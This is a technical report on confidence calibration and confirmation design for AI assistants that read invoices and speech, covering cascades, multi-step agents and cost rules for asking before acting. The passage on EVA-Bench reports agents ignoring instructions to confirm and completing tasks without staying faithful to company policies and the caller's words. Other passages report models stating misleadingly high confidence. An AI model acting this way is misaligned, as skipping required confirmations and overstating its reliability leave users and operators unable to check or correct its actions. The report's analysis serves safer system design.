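Asking a model to state its confidence takes only a sentence in the prompt. Lin, Lan and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers, and that training them on human preferences may reinforce this tendency. A related method is to show the model its answer, ask whether the evidence supports it, and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score.

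This kind of self-check doesn't work reliably across models. On AQUA-Bench, which includes questions that don't fit their recordings, Grace and Wang found an AUROC of 0.910 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.270 for Phi-4-Multimodal. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that Phi-4's wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones. Kuan and colleagues also found that the best method varied much more between models on unanswerable questions and invented sounds than on ordinary questions.

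Training can improve stated confidence. *VL-Calibration* has a model describe the picture and state its confidence in that description, then reason about the question and state its confidence in the reasoning. As *VL-Calibration* (2026) explains, the overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

Overall confidence = 2 × *c*(seeing) × *c*(reasoning) / (*c*(seeing) + *c*(reasoning))

Separate scores for the picture and the reasoning are useful because they help show whether a better photograph is needed. The formula for combining them is more doubtful, because it can give too high a score. If the model has a confidence of 0.5 in the invoice total and 0.95 in its reasoning, the overall score is 0.66. But if a right answer requires both to be right, its probability can't be more than 0.5. Training may adjust the two scores to compensate, but then they can't be read as the probabilities that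 the total and the reasoning are right.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this training method on two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The training lowered the ECE but did not improve two measures of whether the stated confidence was grounded in the model's own description and reasoning. This grounding was consistently weakest for vision. A model can therefore learn to give confidence scores that match its average accuracy without basing them on how well it saw the picture, and a developer who checked only the ECE would not notice.

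### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, instead of scoring one answer. Suppose a developer wants 90% coverage and has 99 invoices with known totals. For each invoice, the developer records the probability the photo reader gave the true total. If that probability is at least 0.30 for 90 of the 99 invoices, 0.30 becomes the cut-off for including a total in the set.

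For a new invoice, the reader gives 1,580 a probability of 0.55, 1,530 a probability of 0.40 and 1,560 a probability of 0.05. The set is then {1,580, 1,530}. The set for a sharp photograph would usually contain one amount. The reader's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for the 90% guarantee to hold, although poor probabilities produce larger sets.

The guarantee holds on average over all invoices. If one invoice in ten is blurred, coverage of 94% on the clear ones and 54% on the blurred ones still gives 90% overall. A user with a blurred invoice might get much less protection than that 90%.

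The method also assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their probabilities. This is reasonable for a steady flow of similar invoices from unconnected customers. It fails when a fraudster designs an invoice to deceive the reader, and across the steps of a single task. If an assistant misreads a supplier's name at step 2, it searches for the wrong company at step 3 and compares the wrong prices at step 4. The assistant's own mistake produced these later steps, so they can't be treated as new samples from the same mix as the developer's test cases.

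Lin, Lan and colleagues describe extensions of conformal methods that allow for gradual change or limited departures from exchangeability. They conclude that the standard methods don't directly cover tasks in which each step depends on everything before it.

### How doubt gets lost between components

Even a good score is useless if the next component never receives it. In a cascade, the recogniser may give "thirty-two" a probability of 0.52 and "twenty-two" 0.47, but the language model usually receives only "Set the temperature to 32". It would receive the same sentence if the recogniser had been 99% sure.

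In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe "confidence laundering", in which one component passes an uncertain decision to the next as a complete sentence or a valid tool call, and the next component treats it as more reliable than it is. Checking the result afterwards may reveal a problem, but it can't recover the alternatives that the first component considered.

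In their experiments, giving the next component a signal of the earlier uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. This supports passing the uncertainty along, but lower overconfidence alone doesn't prove that decisions improved, because a model that gave everything a low confidence score would also be less overconfident.

Shi and colleagues argue, as Lin, Lan and colleagues do, that one number is not enough, and they propose passing on part of the first model's internal state. That may preserve more information, but people can't easily read it, and it would be hard to use between products from different companies. Passing on the two candidate numbers and their probabilities would already be a large improvement for a thermostat command.

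*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example of how a cascade can lose information. In a noisy recording, someone said "Heat down". Whisper transcribed this as "Feet down", and the language model produced a command to deactivate the feet. A speech-native model correctly chose to lower the heat. The cascade might have done the same if the language model had received a list of alternatives that included "heat", because household devices don't control feet. When the transcript was correct, however, having the exact words sometimes helped the cascade.

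A simpler approach is to warn the language model. The instructions for cascades in *EVA-Bench* (2026) tell it to treat garbled text as a likely transcription error and ask for clarification. This could catch "Feet down", but "Set the temperature to 32" isn't garbled, so the warning gives the model no reason to question it.

### Passing on alternatives and word scores

In *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could use the alternatives directly. They put vertical bars between possible words, as in "did denver game|gain", and in the most successful format they kept only words with a probability of at least 0.3. The models answered questions about documents in one test and classified requests about air travel in the other.

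| Test and model | Best transcript only | With alternatives | True text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, GPT-3.5, no worked example | 36.5% | 35.3% | 42.5% |
| Documents, GPT-3.5, one worked example | 43.0% | 44.7% | 47.9% |
| Documents, BLOOMZ-3B, one worked example | 27.1% | 24.3% | 36.7% |
| Air travel, GPT-3.5, no worked example | 84.6% | 85.0% | 88.1% |

The gains for GPT-3.5 were small and depended on the prompt. The much smaller BLOOMZ model did worse with the extra words. On recordings where more than about 70% of the words were wrong, even GPT-3.5 did better with the best transcript alone, because most of the alternatives were wrong too.

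The format also couldn't show that a word might be absent, only that it might be a different word, such as "game" instead of "gain". Everson and colleagues deleted cases where there might be no word. This matters for payments because the language model would get no indication that it was uncertain whether the user had said "not".

Confidence scores for individual words have a similarly mixed record. In *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures* (Naderi, Hermann and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 corrected transcripts of audiobook speech only if they contained at least one word with a score below 0.7.

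| Recogniser | Word error rate before | After GPT-3.5 | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 8.13% | 6.55% | 5.65% |
| Whisper Medium | 4.27% | 3.42% | 3.54% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2.78% | 2.86% | 3.21% |

Correction helped the weaker recognisers but slightly harmed the strongest one. Based on the scores, 53% of Large v3's transcripts were still sent for correction, although few of its words were wrong, so the language model had many chances to introduce errors into correct text. Naderi and colleagues also tried giving GPT-3.5 a list of the low-scoring words and telling it to change nothing else. On another set of recordings, this reduced Whisper Tiny's error rate from 8.51% to 7.55%, a smaller improvement than unrestricted correction achieved (6.65%), perhaps because the scores missed some of the wrong words.

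Several complete transcripts may be more useful than one transcript with scores. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which a language model made transcripts worse when it received only the recogniser's best one. In another study, a model received a list of candidate transcripts after a series of preparatory questions. Its output had fewer errors than the best candidate, so it must have combined correct parts from different candidates.

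These experiments used language models that are now several generations old, and none of the scores measured tool calls. Newer models may handle alternatives better. For an assistant that acts, alternatives help mainly by showing when a value is uncertain, rather than by lowering the word error rate. If the payment software receives both 1,580 and 1,530, it can hold the payment and ask the user, even if the language model can't work out which is right.

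### From five fields to one correct payment

A payment is correct only if several values are all right. Suppose an assistant reads five fields from each invoice and gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%.

Errors on an invoice often have a common cause, such as a blurred photograph. Suppose an assistant reads five fields on each of 1,000 invoices, and each field is read correctly 98% of the time. Each field is then wrong on 20 invoices, which makes 100 errors in total. If the errors all fall on the same 20 invoices, 98% of the invoices are entirely correct. If no two errors fall on the same invoice, 100 invoices contain an error and only 90% are entirely correct. From the five accuracy figures alone, we can conclude only that the share of entirely correct invoices is between 90% and 98%.

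The range can be much wider when tasks are longer and confidence is lower. Lin, Lan and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent must succeed at both of two steps. A hidden coin decides the outcome of each step, and the agent always gives a confidence of 1/2.

Multiplying calibrated confidence scores for each step doesn't always give a calibrated score for the whole task. Suppose a task needs two steps to succeed, each step has a confidence score of 1/2, and a single coin flip decides both outcomes. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. Their product is 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. If the first step instead succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, each score is still calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds. The product can therefore be too low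 or too high.

Multiplication does work with the right probabilities:

*P*(all right) = *P*(step 1 right) × *P*(step 2 right | step 1 right) × *P*(step 3 right | steps 1 and 2 right) × …

Each factor in the formula is conditional on everything before it having gone well, unlike an ordinary confidence score. Small risks add up quickly. If each step has a 98% chance of success when all earlier steps have succeeded, a 50-step task has a 36% chance of finishing without an error. The chance of completing the task can be higher, because many agents can repair a failed step, for example by repeating a search.

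Overconfidence at each step may distort the estimated chance of completing a task more than shared errors do. Lin, Lan and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied its confidence scores. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. Errors tended to occur together in only one condition, and that tendency was weak and barely distinguishable from chance. In that condition, compounded overconfidence raised the estimated chance of success by 0.468. Dependence between errors had about a tenth of that effect (0.048), and errors that occur together make a product of step accuracies too low. Because unrelated questions should show little dependence, the balance may differ in other tasks.

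### Confidence over tasks of up to 50 steps

Lin, Lan and colleagues tested how four models' stated confidence changes during a task. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 questions by searching for documents, with at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B carried out household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation, with at most 50 steps per chore. At every step, each model output a probability that it would complete the task.

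The researchers compared these statements with a baseline that used only the step number. They fitted this baseline to the results of other runs, so it could learn, for example, that a chore still unfinished at step 40 usually fails.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | ECE, stated | ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 65.7% | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
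| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | 51.4% | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | 31.7% | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On the chores, the step number was clearly better than stated confidence by both measures. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means it tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed. On the questions, Qwen2.5's stated confidence ranked the runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini's stated confidence ranked its runs reliably better than the step number, which carried almost no information because the runs averaged only 2.7 steps. However, Gemini's ECE was 0.248, about twice Qwen2.5's on the same questions, although Gemini completed more of them.

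The ECE comparison is a little unfair, because the baseline had learned from past results and the models had not. Recalibrating the stated confidence in the same way reduced its ECE to 0.028 for Qwen2.5, 0.008 for Qwen3.5 and below 0.001 for Llama. But Llama's AUROC was then 0.498, about the level of chance. The correction had made its confidence almost constant, so the score was well calibrated but gave no useful information.

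Calibration also changed during the tasks, which a single ECE for all steps did not show. The next table shows the average stated chance of success at different steps minus the actual success rate among runs that reached those steps. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +0.245 | +0.608 |
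| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were more overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 observations. One likely reason is that the easier tasks had already finished. Most of the remaining runs were going badly, and the models didn't lower their estimates enough.

Pooling early and late steps can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model always states a 60% chance of success, but the actual success rate is 80% at early steps and 40% at late ones. If there are equally many of each, the pooled success rate is 60% and the pooled ECE is zero. For Qwen2.5, a single correction fitted to all the steps reduced the pooled ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Developers therefore need to check calibration separately for early and late steps.

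Confidence in individual steps didn't reveal the late overconfidence either. Late in the chores, Qwen3.5's confidence in its next action was 0.311 too low on average, while its confidence in the whole task was 0.420 too high.

The chores gave clearer evidence that errors cluster. For Qwen3.5, multiplying together the average accuracies of the first 20 steps predicted that 49.0% of runs would have no errors by that point, but 62.2% had none. After 50 steps, the predicted share was 13.9% and the actual share was 27.4%.

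None of the tasks involved photographs or speech, and the two models that attempted the long tasks were small, so the results don't show how well a leading commercial assistant would estimate its chances of success while processing scanned invoices. But it would be risky to assume, without testing, that the assistant's stated confidence predicts success better than a count of the steps it has taken.

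Errors also came early in the chores. Among runs with an error, the first one came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5 and a fifth for Llama. Average confidence in the action at that step was 0.86 for Qwen3.5 and 0.84 for Llama. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to at least as good a position as before the error, yet only 10.0% of Qwen3.5's runs and 7.8% of Llama's succeeded.

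## When to act, confirm, ask or hand over

Whether an assistant should act or ask depends on its confidence, the harm a mistake would do and the trouble a question would cause. Being 98% sure of its interpretation may be enough for an assistant to switch on a lamp, but it is far too little for a large bank transfer.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a reading is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *q* the cost of a question, including the user's time. A question exposes only some errors, so let *r* be the share it exposes. An assistant that acts without asking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. One that asks first pays *q* and keeps only the errors that the question missed, which cost (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*L* on average. Asking is therefore cheaper when:

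*r*(1 − *p*)*L* > *q*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *q*/(*rL*)

If a wrong account number would lose the plumber's whole 1,580 pounds, and a question costs one pound and exposes every error, the assistant should ask whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/1,580, or about 0.9994. If switching on the wrong lamp does 5 pence worth of harm and a question costs 2 pence, the assistant should ask only when *p* is below 0.6.

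The loss also differs between the fields of one payment. Reading 1,580 as 1,530 leaves the plumber 50 pounds short. If that counts as a loss of 50 pounds, the threshold for the amount is 0.98. An assistant that is 99% sure of both fields should ask about the account number but not the amount.

Questions are often less effective than this example assumes. In Ray and Barres's simulated calls, a read-back alone corrected only 26% of wrong values. If *r* is 0.26, the threshold for the account number barely changes, at 0.998. But a question about the lamp then saves at most 1.3 pence and costs 2 pence, so it is never worth asking.

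A question can also do harm, because a caller may mishear a correct read-back and change it to a wrong one. If this happens to a share *s* of the right readings, asking is worthwhile only when (*r*(1 − *p*) − *sp*)*L* > *q*. At a *p* of 0.999, another spoken question does more harm than good once *s* exceeds about one in a thousand, even if it catches every wrong reading.

Latif and colleagues derive a similar rule for voice agents. They give a correct action a gain *G*, a wrong action a cost *C* and a question a cost *κ*. Acting yields *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and a question that always settles the matter yields *G* − *κ*, so acting is at least as good when:

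*p* ≥ 1 − *κ*/(*G* + *C*)

The sum *G* + *C* corresponds to *L*, since a wrong action forfeits the gain and does damage. With *G* at 1 and *κ* at 0.3, the agent needs a *p* of 0.85 to act when the potential damage is 1, and 0.97 when it is 10. The thresholds fall if questions are less reliable. If a question settles the matter only 80% of the time, and the agent otherwise does nothing, at a loss of 0.5, the thresholds are 0.70 and 0.95.

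In their version, *p* is the probability that the action is right, which requires that the speech was meant for the agent, the speaker was allowed to make the request, and the agent recovered the content correctly. So *p* can't be higher than the probability of the least likely condition. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, *p* is 0.86. Even a perfect transcript would raise it only to 0.90, which is too low for the higher-stakes action.

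### When the stated probability is wrong

Poor calibration matters most when it moves a reading across the threshold. Suppose a photo reader gives an account number a score of 0.9995, but readings with that score are right only 98% of the time. The assistant then makes the payment, with an expected loss of 31.60 pounds, to avoid a question that costs one pound. Underconfidence leads to unnecessary questions. If a lamp command scores 0.5, but commands with that score are right 95% of the time, the assistant spends 2 pence on a question to prevent an average loss of a quarter of a penny. Mistaking 0.8 for 0.9, or the reverse, doesn't change what the assistant does with the lamp, because both scores are above the threshold of 0.6.

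Very high thresholds are also hard to test. To be 95% confident that fewer than one account number in 1,580 is wrong, a developer would need about 4,700 comparable readings with no errors. Few developers will have that many blurred invoices with known answers. Payments also tend to come at the end of a task, and Lin, Lan and colleagues found that agents were most overconfident late in their tasks. For actions where a mistake would do the most harm, confirming every time is therefore more practical than relying on a confidence score.

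Latif and colleagues simulated an overconfident recogniser by inflating its scores, for example from 0.55 to 0.79. Decision rules that ignored the risk of an action then acted wrongly on about 7% of high-risk requests, up from about 1.4%. Rules that considered risk stayed at or below 0.3% if the researchers had calibrated or tuned them on data, but an untuned set of handwritten rules that also considered risk reached 7.4%.

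### Accept, confirm or reject

Older spoken dialogue systems, such as automated telephone lines, used the speech recogniser's confidence score to decide how to handle a request. They accepted the request if the score was high, asked the caller to confirm it if the score was middling, and rejected it if the score was low, usually by asking the caller to try again.

A second, lower threshold is useful because a read-back saves time only if the guess is likely enough to be right. Suppose a read-back takes 3 seconds, and asking the user to repeat the request takes 6 and always makes it clear. Reading back the best guess then takes 3 seconds if it is right and 9 if it is wrong, while asking for a repeat straight away always takes 6. The read-back is quicker on average only when *p*, the probability that the guess is right, is above 0.5.

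Later systems tracked the probabilities of several possible intentions and chose the action with the highest expected reward, which could be asking the user to confirm. Latif and colleagues argue that current audio agents have largely abandoned this approach. In these agents, a language model goes straight from the input to a tool call, without tracking the alternatives or the consequences of being wrong. The researchers compared nine agents and found that none had an explicit mechanism for deciding whether a request was meant for the agent or whose request to follow.

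Most of those nine are research systems, and the comparison relies on their developers' descriptions. Latif and colleagues accept that commercial products already confirm risky actions, so their criticism applies more clearly to research agents than to services such as a bank's telephone line.

The old confidence rule also isn't enough by itself. Latif and colleagues tested several rules on 200,000 simulated requests. About 30% of the requests weren't meant for the agent, and 40% involved a high-risk action.

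| Decision rule | Wrong actions | Wrong high-risk actions | Requests that led to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 58.7% | 58.5% | 0.0% |
| Act if confident of the words, otherwise ask | 14.0% | 14.2% | 65.5% |
| Also check who spoke and to whom | 1.4% | 1.4% | 58.9% |
| Also confirm every high-risk action | 0.8% | 0.00% | 65.6% |

The second and fourth rules led to questions about equally often, but the second led to far more mistakes. It didn't include a check on whether the request was meant for the agent, and it triggered questions about unclear words even when little was at stake. The zero for the fourth rule means the simulated questions never led to a wrong high-risk action, which is unlikely with real callers. The fourth rule had the best overall result at the standard penalty of 0.3 for asking a question. When the researchers raised that penalty to 1, or reduced high-risk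 actions to 10–20% of requests, rules tuned on data did better and triggered questions on only 35–45% of requests.

Results were similar for recorded audio. Latif and colleagues used recordings from smart glasses that included requests to the assistant and side talk (speech meant for someone else). When Qwen2-Audio acted directly, it carried out a tool call for 41.2% of the side talk. The old confidence rule reduced this only to 36.5%, the best prompt they tried reduced it to 19.4%, and a tuned rule based on the addressee, the words and the risk reduced it to 7.9%.

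The model on its own served 88.4% of the genuine requests. The tuned rule would serve 84.6% if every question succeeded and 79.0% if four in five did. Nobody answered the questions, so both success rates are assumptions. The study used only open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

The agent should stay silent, rather than ask a question, when it is unlikely that anyone is addressing it. If the gain is 1, the penalty for asking is 0.3 and the penalty for ignoring a real request is 0.5, asking is worthwhile only when there is more than a 20% chance that someone is addressing the agent. Latif and colleagues suggest a higher threshold in practice, since questioning a bystander also has social drawbacks.

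### Thresholds for drones and headsets

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, use two confidence thresholds for spoken commands to a group of drones. Whisper transcribes the command, and a small language model extracts the action and the target and gives a confidence from 0 to 1. The system rejects actions that a drone can't currently perform, such as landing when it isn't flying. If the confidence is below the lower threshold, the system asks the operator to repeat the command. If more than one drone fits, it asks the operator which one they mean. Critical commands, such as aborting a mission, need confirmation at any confidence. Other commands need confirmation between the two thresholds and run without it above the upper one.

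The language model also corrects likely mishearings and lowers its confidence by at least 0.1 when it does. This penalty is rather crude because the minimum is the same for every correction. "Drone too" almost certainly means "drone two", but changing "Sophie" to "show feed" is a much bolder guess.

Ameri and colleagues tested the system with 10,000 rounds of synthetic commands, based on 14 voice samples. In noise, the share of commands with the right action and target rose from 42.5% to 62.9% with the repairs, and the rate of critical commands executed in error fell from 0.414 to 0.153. In clean audio, that error rate fell from 0.320 to 0.074.

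These tests validated the repairs but not the thresholds. Ameri and colleagues don't give the threshold values or compare alternatives, and they leave refining the thresholds to future work. No operator took part to answer confirmation requests, so the always-confirm rule was also untested. An attentive operator asked to confirm every critical command would probably have stopped nearly all the remaining errors.

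Confirmation also takes time, which could be dangerous if the operator urgently needs to abort. The drones have a "suspend" command that makes them hover, so the system could suspend the mission immediately and then ask whether to abort it. Hovering is easy to reverse if the system misheard.

*Say It or Grab It?* (Elahimanesh, Evangelista Belo and colleagues, 2026) describes ConverseMR, a system that uses a single confidence threshold. It lets people wearing a mixed-reality headset move virtual panels by voice, for example to make a recipe follow them around the kitchen. GPT-5.2 interprets each request and gives a confidence score. Above 80%, the system makes the change and tells the user what it did. If confidence is low or the request has several plausible meanings, it asks a question first. It has no rule requiring confirmation regardless of confidence, but the user can undo any change.

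If asking always prevents a mistake, and a mistake is five times as bad as asking, the cost rule gives a confidence threshold of 0.8. That seems reasonable for a misplaced recipe. For a 1,580-pound payment, the same threshold would make sense only if asking were as bad as losing 316 pounds.

In a study with 24 people, 103 of 988 voice commands (10.4%) required clarification. The system identified the user's goal correctly for 96.0% of the high-confidence commands, although only 49.1% of their transcripts were fully correct. These results support acting without confirmation when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. They don't show that 80% is the best confidence threshold, because the researchers tried no other. The median confidence was 86%, so raising the threshold to that level could have sent about half of the commands to clarification.

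### Four ways to ask

The cost rule treats all questions alike, but their wording affects how many errors they expose.

| Question | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | The user has changed their mind | Any misreading that the user can't see |
| "I'll pay 1,580 pounds. Is that right?" | A wrong amount, if the user knows the right one | Errors in fields that the assistant doesn't mention |
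| "Is the total 1,580 or 1,530?" | Which of two likely readings is right | A third value, unless the user can say "neither" |
| "Please photograph the total again" or "Please type the total" | Errors caused by blur or noise | Unclear wording and forged details |

Asking "Are you sure?" is the weakest of these for catching misreadings, because a user who is sure they want to pay the plumber doesn't know that the assistant has misread the total as 1,530.

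A read-back gives users something to compare. It works best for facts they know independently, such as a price they agreed on the phone. It doesn't help against a forged account number if the user checks the number against the same forged invoice, because the two will match and *r* is zero however carefully the user looks.

Reading values back aloud can also introduce errors. *EVA-Bench* tested 12 voice systems on 213 simulated customer-service scenarios and found that errors in what the agents said aloud were concentrated in codes. The agents substituted or dropped characters, or confused ones that sound alike. A caller who hears a wrong confirmation code can't tell from the context that it is wrong. If the caller already knows the code, a spoken error can lead them to "correct" a value that the system had stored correctly.

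The system may also miss the caller's answer to a read-back. That answer is usually either short, such as "yes", or spelled out, such as "P, A, T, E, L", and many of the cascades in *EVA-Bench* often failed to respond to both kinds of speech.

Exact values matter in these calls. Across the seven cascades, accuracy in transcribing names, codes and similar details correlated with task completion at 0.93. Systems with less than 70% accuracy on these details completed 37% of the tasks, compared with 60% for the others. The systems also used different language models, so transcription accuracy may not explain the whole gap, and the figures don't measure how many errors a read-back would fix. If the user has a screen, displaying the value at least avoids errors in the assistant's speech.

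When an assistant offers two readings, "yes" doesn't answer the question, so the assistant can tell when the user hasn't really chosen. But the answers must sound different. Latif and colleagues give the example of asking "fifteen or fifty?" when a bystander's voice has covered part of an address. The assistant could mishear the reply in the same way, so "one five or five zero?" would be safer. The assistant also needs to know both candidates, but a cascade that passes on only the best transcript discards the alternative.

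An assistant that asks for a new photo should name the problem, such as a blurred total or a missing corner. Otherwise the user may take the same picture again. Typing is often quicker for a single amount, and it avoids both the camera and the speech recogniser.

A developer can compare these options by calculating *r*(1 − *p*)*L* − *q* for each. Suppose two sources disagree about an invoice total, the likelier amount has a probability of 0.69, and a mistake would cost 50 pounds. The expected loss without a question is 15.50 pounds. If asking the user to choose between the two amounts exposes 90% of errors and costs 60 pence, it saves 13.35 pounds on average. Asking for a new photo exposes 95% but costs 2 pounds, so it saves slightly less, about 12.70 pounds. The 90% and 95% are invented values of *r*, and real ones are scarce. Latif and colleagues say that how to phrase targeted questions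 and how often they succeed are open problems.

### Fallbacks when doubt remains

If asking a question doesn't resolve the uncertainty, the assistant needs a fallback to use instead of the requested action. It makes sense to start with the options that burden the user least and still achieve their goal.

The first option is to capture the evidence again, with a closer photo or a repeated phrase. One more attempt usually shows whether this will help. If a lorry is still passing or the caller's accent caused the error, the speech recogniser may well make the same mistake.

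The next option is to switch to another input method. Participants in the ConverseMR study could move panels by hand or with a menu in one part of the session, by voice in another, and by either method in a third. They preferred having both, giving it a median rating of 7 out of 7, compared with 5 for manual control and 4.5 for voice. One participant felt more confident because there was a backup when the system misunderstood. The combined version always came last, when people had had the most practice, so its advantage may be overstated. For a payment, the backup could be a keypad or a list of saved payees.

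A third option is to prepare a reversible draft. For example, the assistant can fill in a payment form without sending it, which reduces *L* to the effort of correcting the form. A draft can also show users what they need to change. After ConverseMR applied a command, participants replaced the setting in 32.4% of cases and adjusted the same panel further in 31.2%. Many apparently worked out what they wanted by seeing the result. This is fine for a recipe panel, but once a transfer has completed, it is too late to make changes.

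Delay is useful when more evidence is likely to arrive. Latif and colleagues propose that a voice agent keep listening as long as the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the delay. If *V* is the value of the best decision available now, *V*′ its value after listening for a further time Δ*t*, and *λ* the cost of each second, the agent should wait while:

E[*V*′] − *V* > *λ*Δ*t*

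They simulated a simpler version that waits for the end of the sentence only before high-risk actions. An agent that acted immediately used the wrong words in 38.6% of the high-risk requests that contained a self-correction. Waiting reduced this to 2.4% and added an average delay of 0.44 seconds. These results come only from simulation, with assumed rates of self-correction. The plumber's payment can wait much longer, because the user doesn't want it to go out before Friday.

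If the doubt remains, a person can take over, but they need the original evidence. A clerk who receives only the note "Pay 1,530 pounds" can't check the amount, just as a language model that receives only a transcript can't check it against the audio. The handover should include the photograph, a close-up of the total, both readings, the user's recorded words and the unsent draft. Latif and colleagues similarly suggest that each tool inside an agent should pass on its output with a confidence score, a rating of how well the tool works in the current conditions, and the stretch of audio it used.

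Keeping recordings raises privacy concerns, especially when they include bystanders. Latif and colleagues recommend discarding speech that wasn't meant for the agent and logging scores rather than raw audio. A company could still attach a short clip to a disputed request and delete it once the clerk has dealt with the case.

The last option is to refuse. The assistant should do this when nobody can confirm a fact the action depends on, or when the user has no authority to request the action. It should say plainly that it has not sent the payment and explain what evidence is missing. Otherwise the user may assume the plumber will be paid on Friday.

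### Recommended practice and tested practice

Developers' advice on confirmations is often sensible, but it isn't evidence that the methods they recommend work. OpenAI advises checking a spoken booking confirmation against the saved appointment. This check would reveal a mismatch between the two, but not a wrong date that appears in both. OpenAI also advises using values the application already has, so the assistant doesn't need to ask about a saved payee's account number. Both recommendations follow from how the systems work, and neither gives a value for *r*.

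In Ray and Barres's tests, agents did better with the stricter prompt, which required confirmation before saving a value, but the simulated callers were cooperative. Real callers may be in a hurry or may not listen to every digit.

Latif and colleagues recommend sending every consequential tool call through a separate decision step, using the audio to judge who is speaking to whom, and requiring more evidence for riskier actions. Their tests on recorded audio support all three recommendations, though the models were small. The tuned decision rule acted on 21.6% of side talk when the model judged from a transcript whether speech was meant for it, and on 7.9% when the same model used the audio. A developer who adds confirmations to a cascade, which transcribes speech before the model processes it, should therefore pass on information from the audio as well as the transcript.

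Agents may also ignore instructions to confirm. *EVA-Bench* scored agents separately on whether they completed the task and whether they stayed faithful to the company's policies, the tool results and what the caller had said. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the highest average for completion, at 0.739, but only 0.360 for faithfulness. The faithfulness score covers more than skipped confirmations, but the results show that an agent can reach the right result without following the rules. Code can block a tool call until the user has confirmed it, as the next section explains.

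### Users who stop reading

People who are asked questions often may start approving without reading. If they do, each extra question lowers *r* in the cost rule for all the questions.

Suppose an assistant prepares 1,000 payments and gets 20 wrong. If it asks about every payment and the user reads only 30% of the questions properly, the user catches about 6 errors. If it asks only about the 100 payments it is least confident about, which include 15 of the errors, and the user reads 90% of those questions properly, the user catches 13 or 14 errors with a tenth of the interruptions. This works only if the assistant's confidence scores rank the payments well, because a random 100 payments would contain about 2 of the errors.

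Latif and colleagues acknowledge that asking and waiting can annoy people. Their computer search for the decision rule with the highest expected utility produced one that never acted and asked a question 78% of the time. They concluded that developers must treat the burden on users as a separate goal. In their recorded-audio tests, the rules that checked who was being addressed responded with a question to roughly a quarter of genuine requests and a third or more of the side talk. Reducing the overall share of questions from 33% to 15% interrupted bystanders less often, but it raised the share of side talk the agent acted on from 7.9% to 13.2%.

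Ameri and colleagues also warn that constant prompts would make their drone system unusable, but they tested it without operators. In the ConverseMR study, four of the 24 participants mentioned the effort of choosing between voice and manual control, and one said that a single failure was enough to make them lose trust and switch to manual control. These comments don't show whether people read confirmations, and the 90-minute sessions were too short to reveal habits that form over weeks.

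The objection is therefore plausible, but these studies don't measure how quickly attention fades or how many errors users miss as a result. A high approval rate wouldn't show whether users had stopped paying attention, because if 98% of payments are right, a user who reads every question carefully will still approve about 98% of them. A better test would put some wrong values in a practice version of the assistant and count how many of them users catch. Repeating the test after a few weeks of normal use would show whether *r* had fallen.

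## Independent checks before a tool runs

A confirmation helps only if the user reads it. Code applies the same test to every payment, so a gate can check some facts before anyone has to ask about them. The simplest checks don't use a model.

### Checks on values

A format check rejects values that can't be valid, such as an account number with a letter in it or a payment date of 31 June. A range check rejects values that are possible but unlikely. If the user caps household repairs at 2,000 pounds, the check rejects a payment of 158,000 pounds caused by a lost decimal point. A thermostat limit of 26 degrees blocks the misheard 32. But both readings of the plumber's total pass, because 1,530 and 1,580 pounds are ordinary prices for a repair.

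The invoice's own arithmetic may show which total is correct. If the invoice lists 1,316.67 pounds before tax and 263.33 pounds of tax, the total should be 1,580.00, not 1,530. The application should do this addition itself, using figures the reader reported separately, because a model biased towards 1,530 may wrongly confirm that total.

A database lookup compares the value with a record that the photograph couldn't have affected. If the account number differs from the one saved for this plumber, the assistant should stop, because it has misread the number, the plumber has changed banks, or the invoice is forged. A lookup doesn't help with a new payee, and it can return the wrong person. A search for a misheard "Reid" may find Mr Reed, whose account is valid, so the name and the account number should both match.

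Some numbers also carry a check digit, which anyone can calculate from the other digits. Most payment cards use the Luhn formula. It doubles every second digit from the right, starting with the one before the check digit, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The number is valid if the digits then add up to a multiple of ten. Suppose the plumber's account number is 5307 1346 and follows this formula.

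| Number as read | Digits after doubling | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5307 1346 (correct) | 1, 3, 0, 7, 2, 3, 8, 6 | 30 | Passes |
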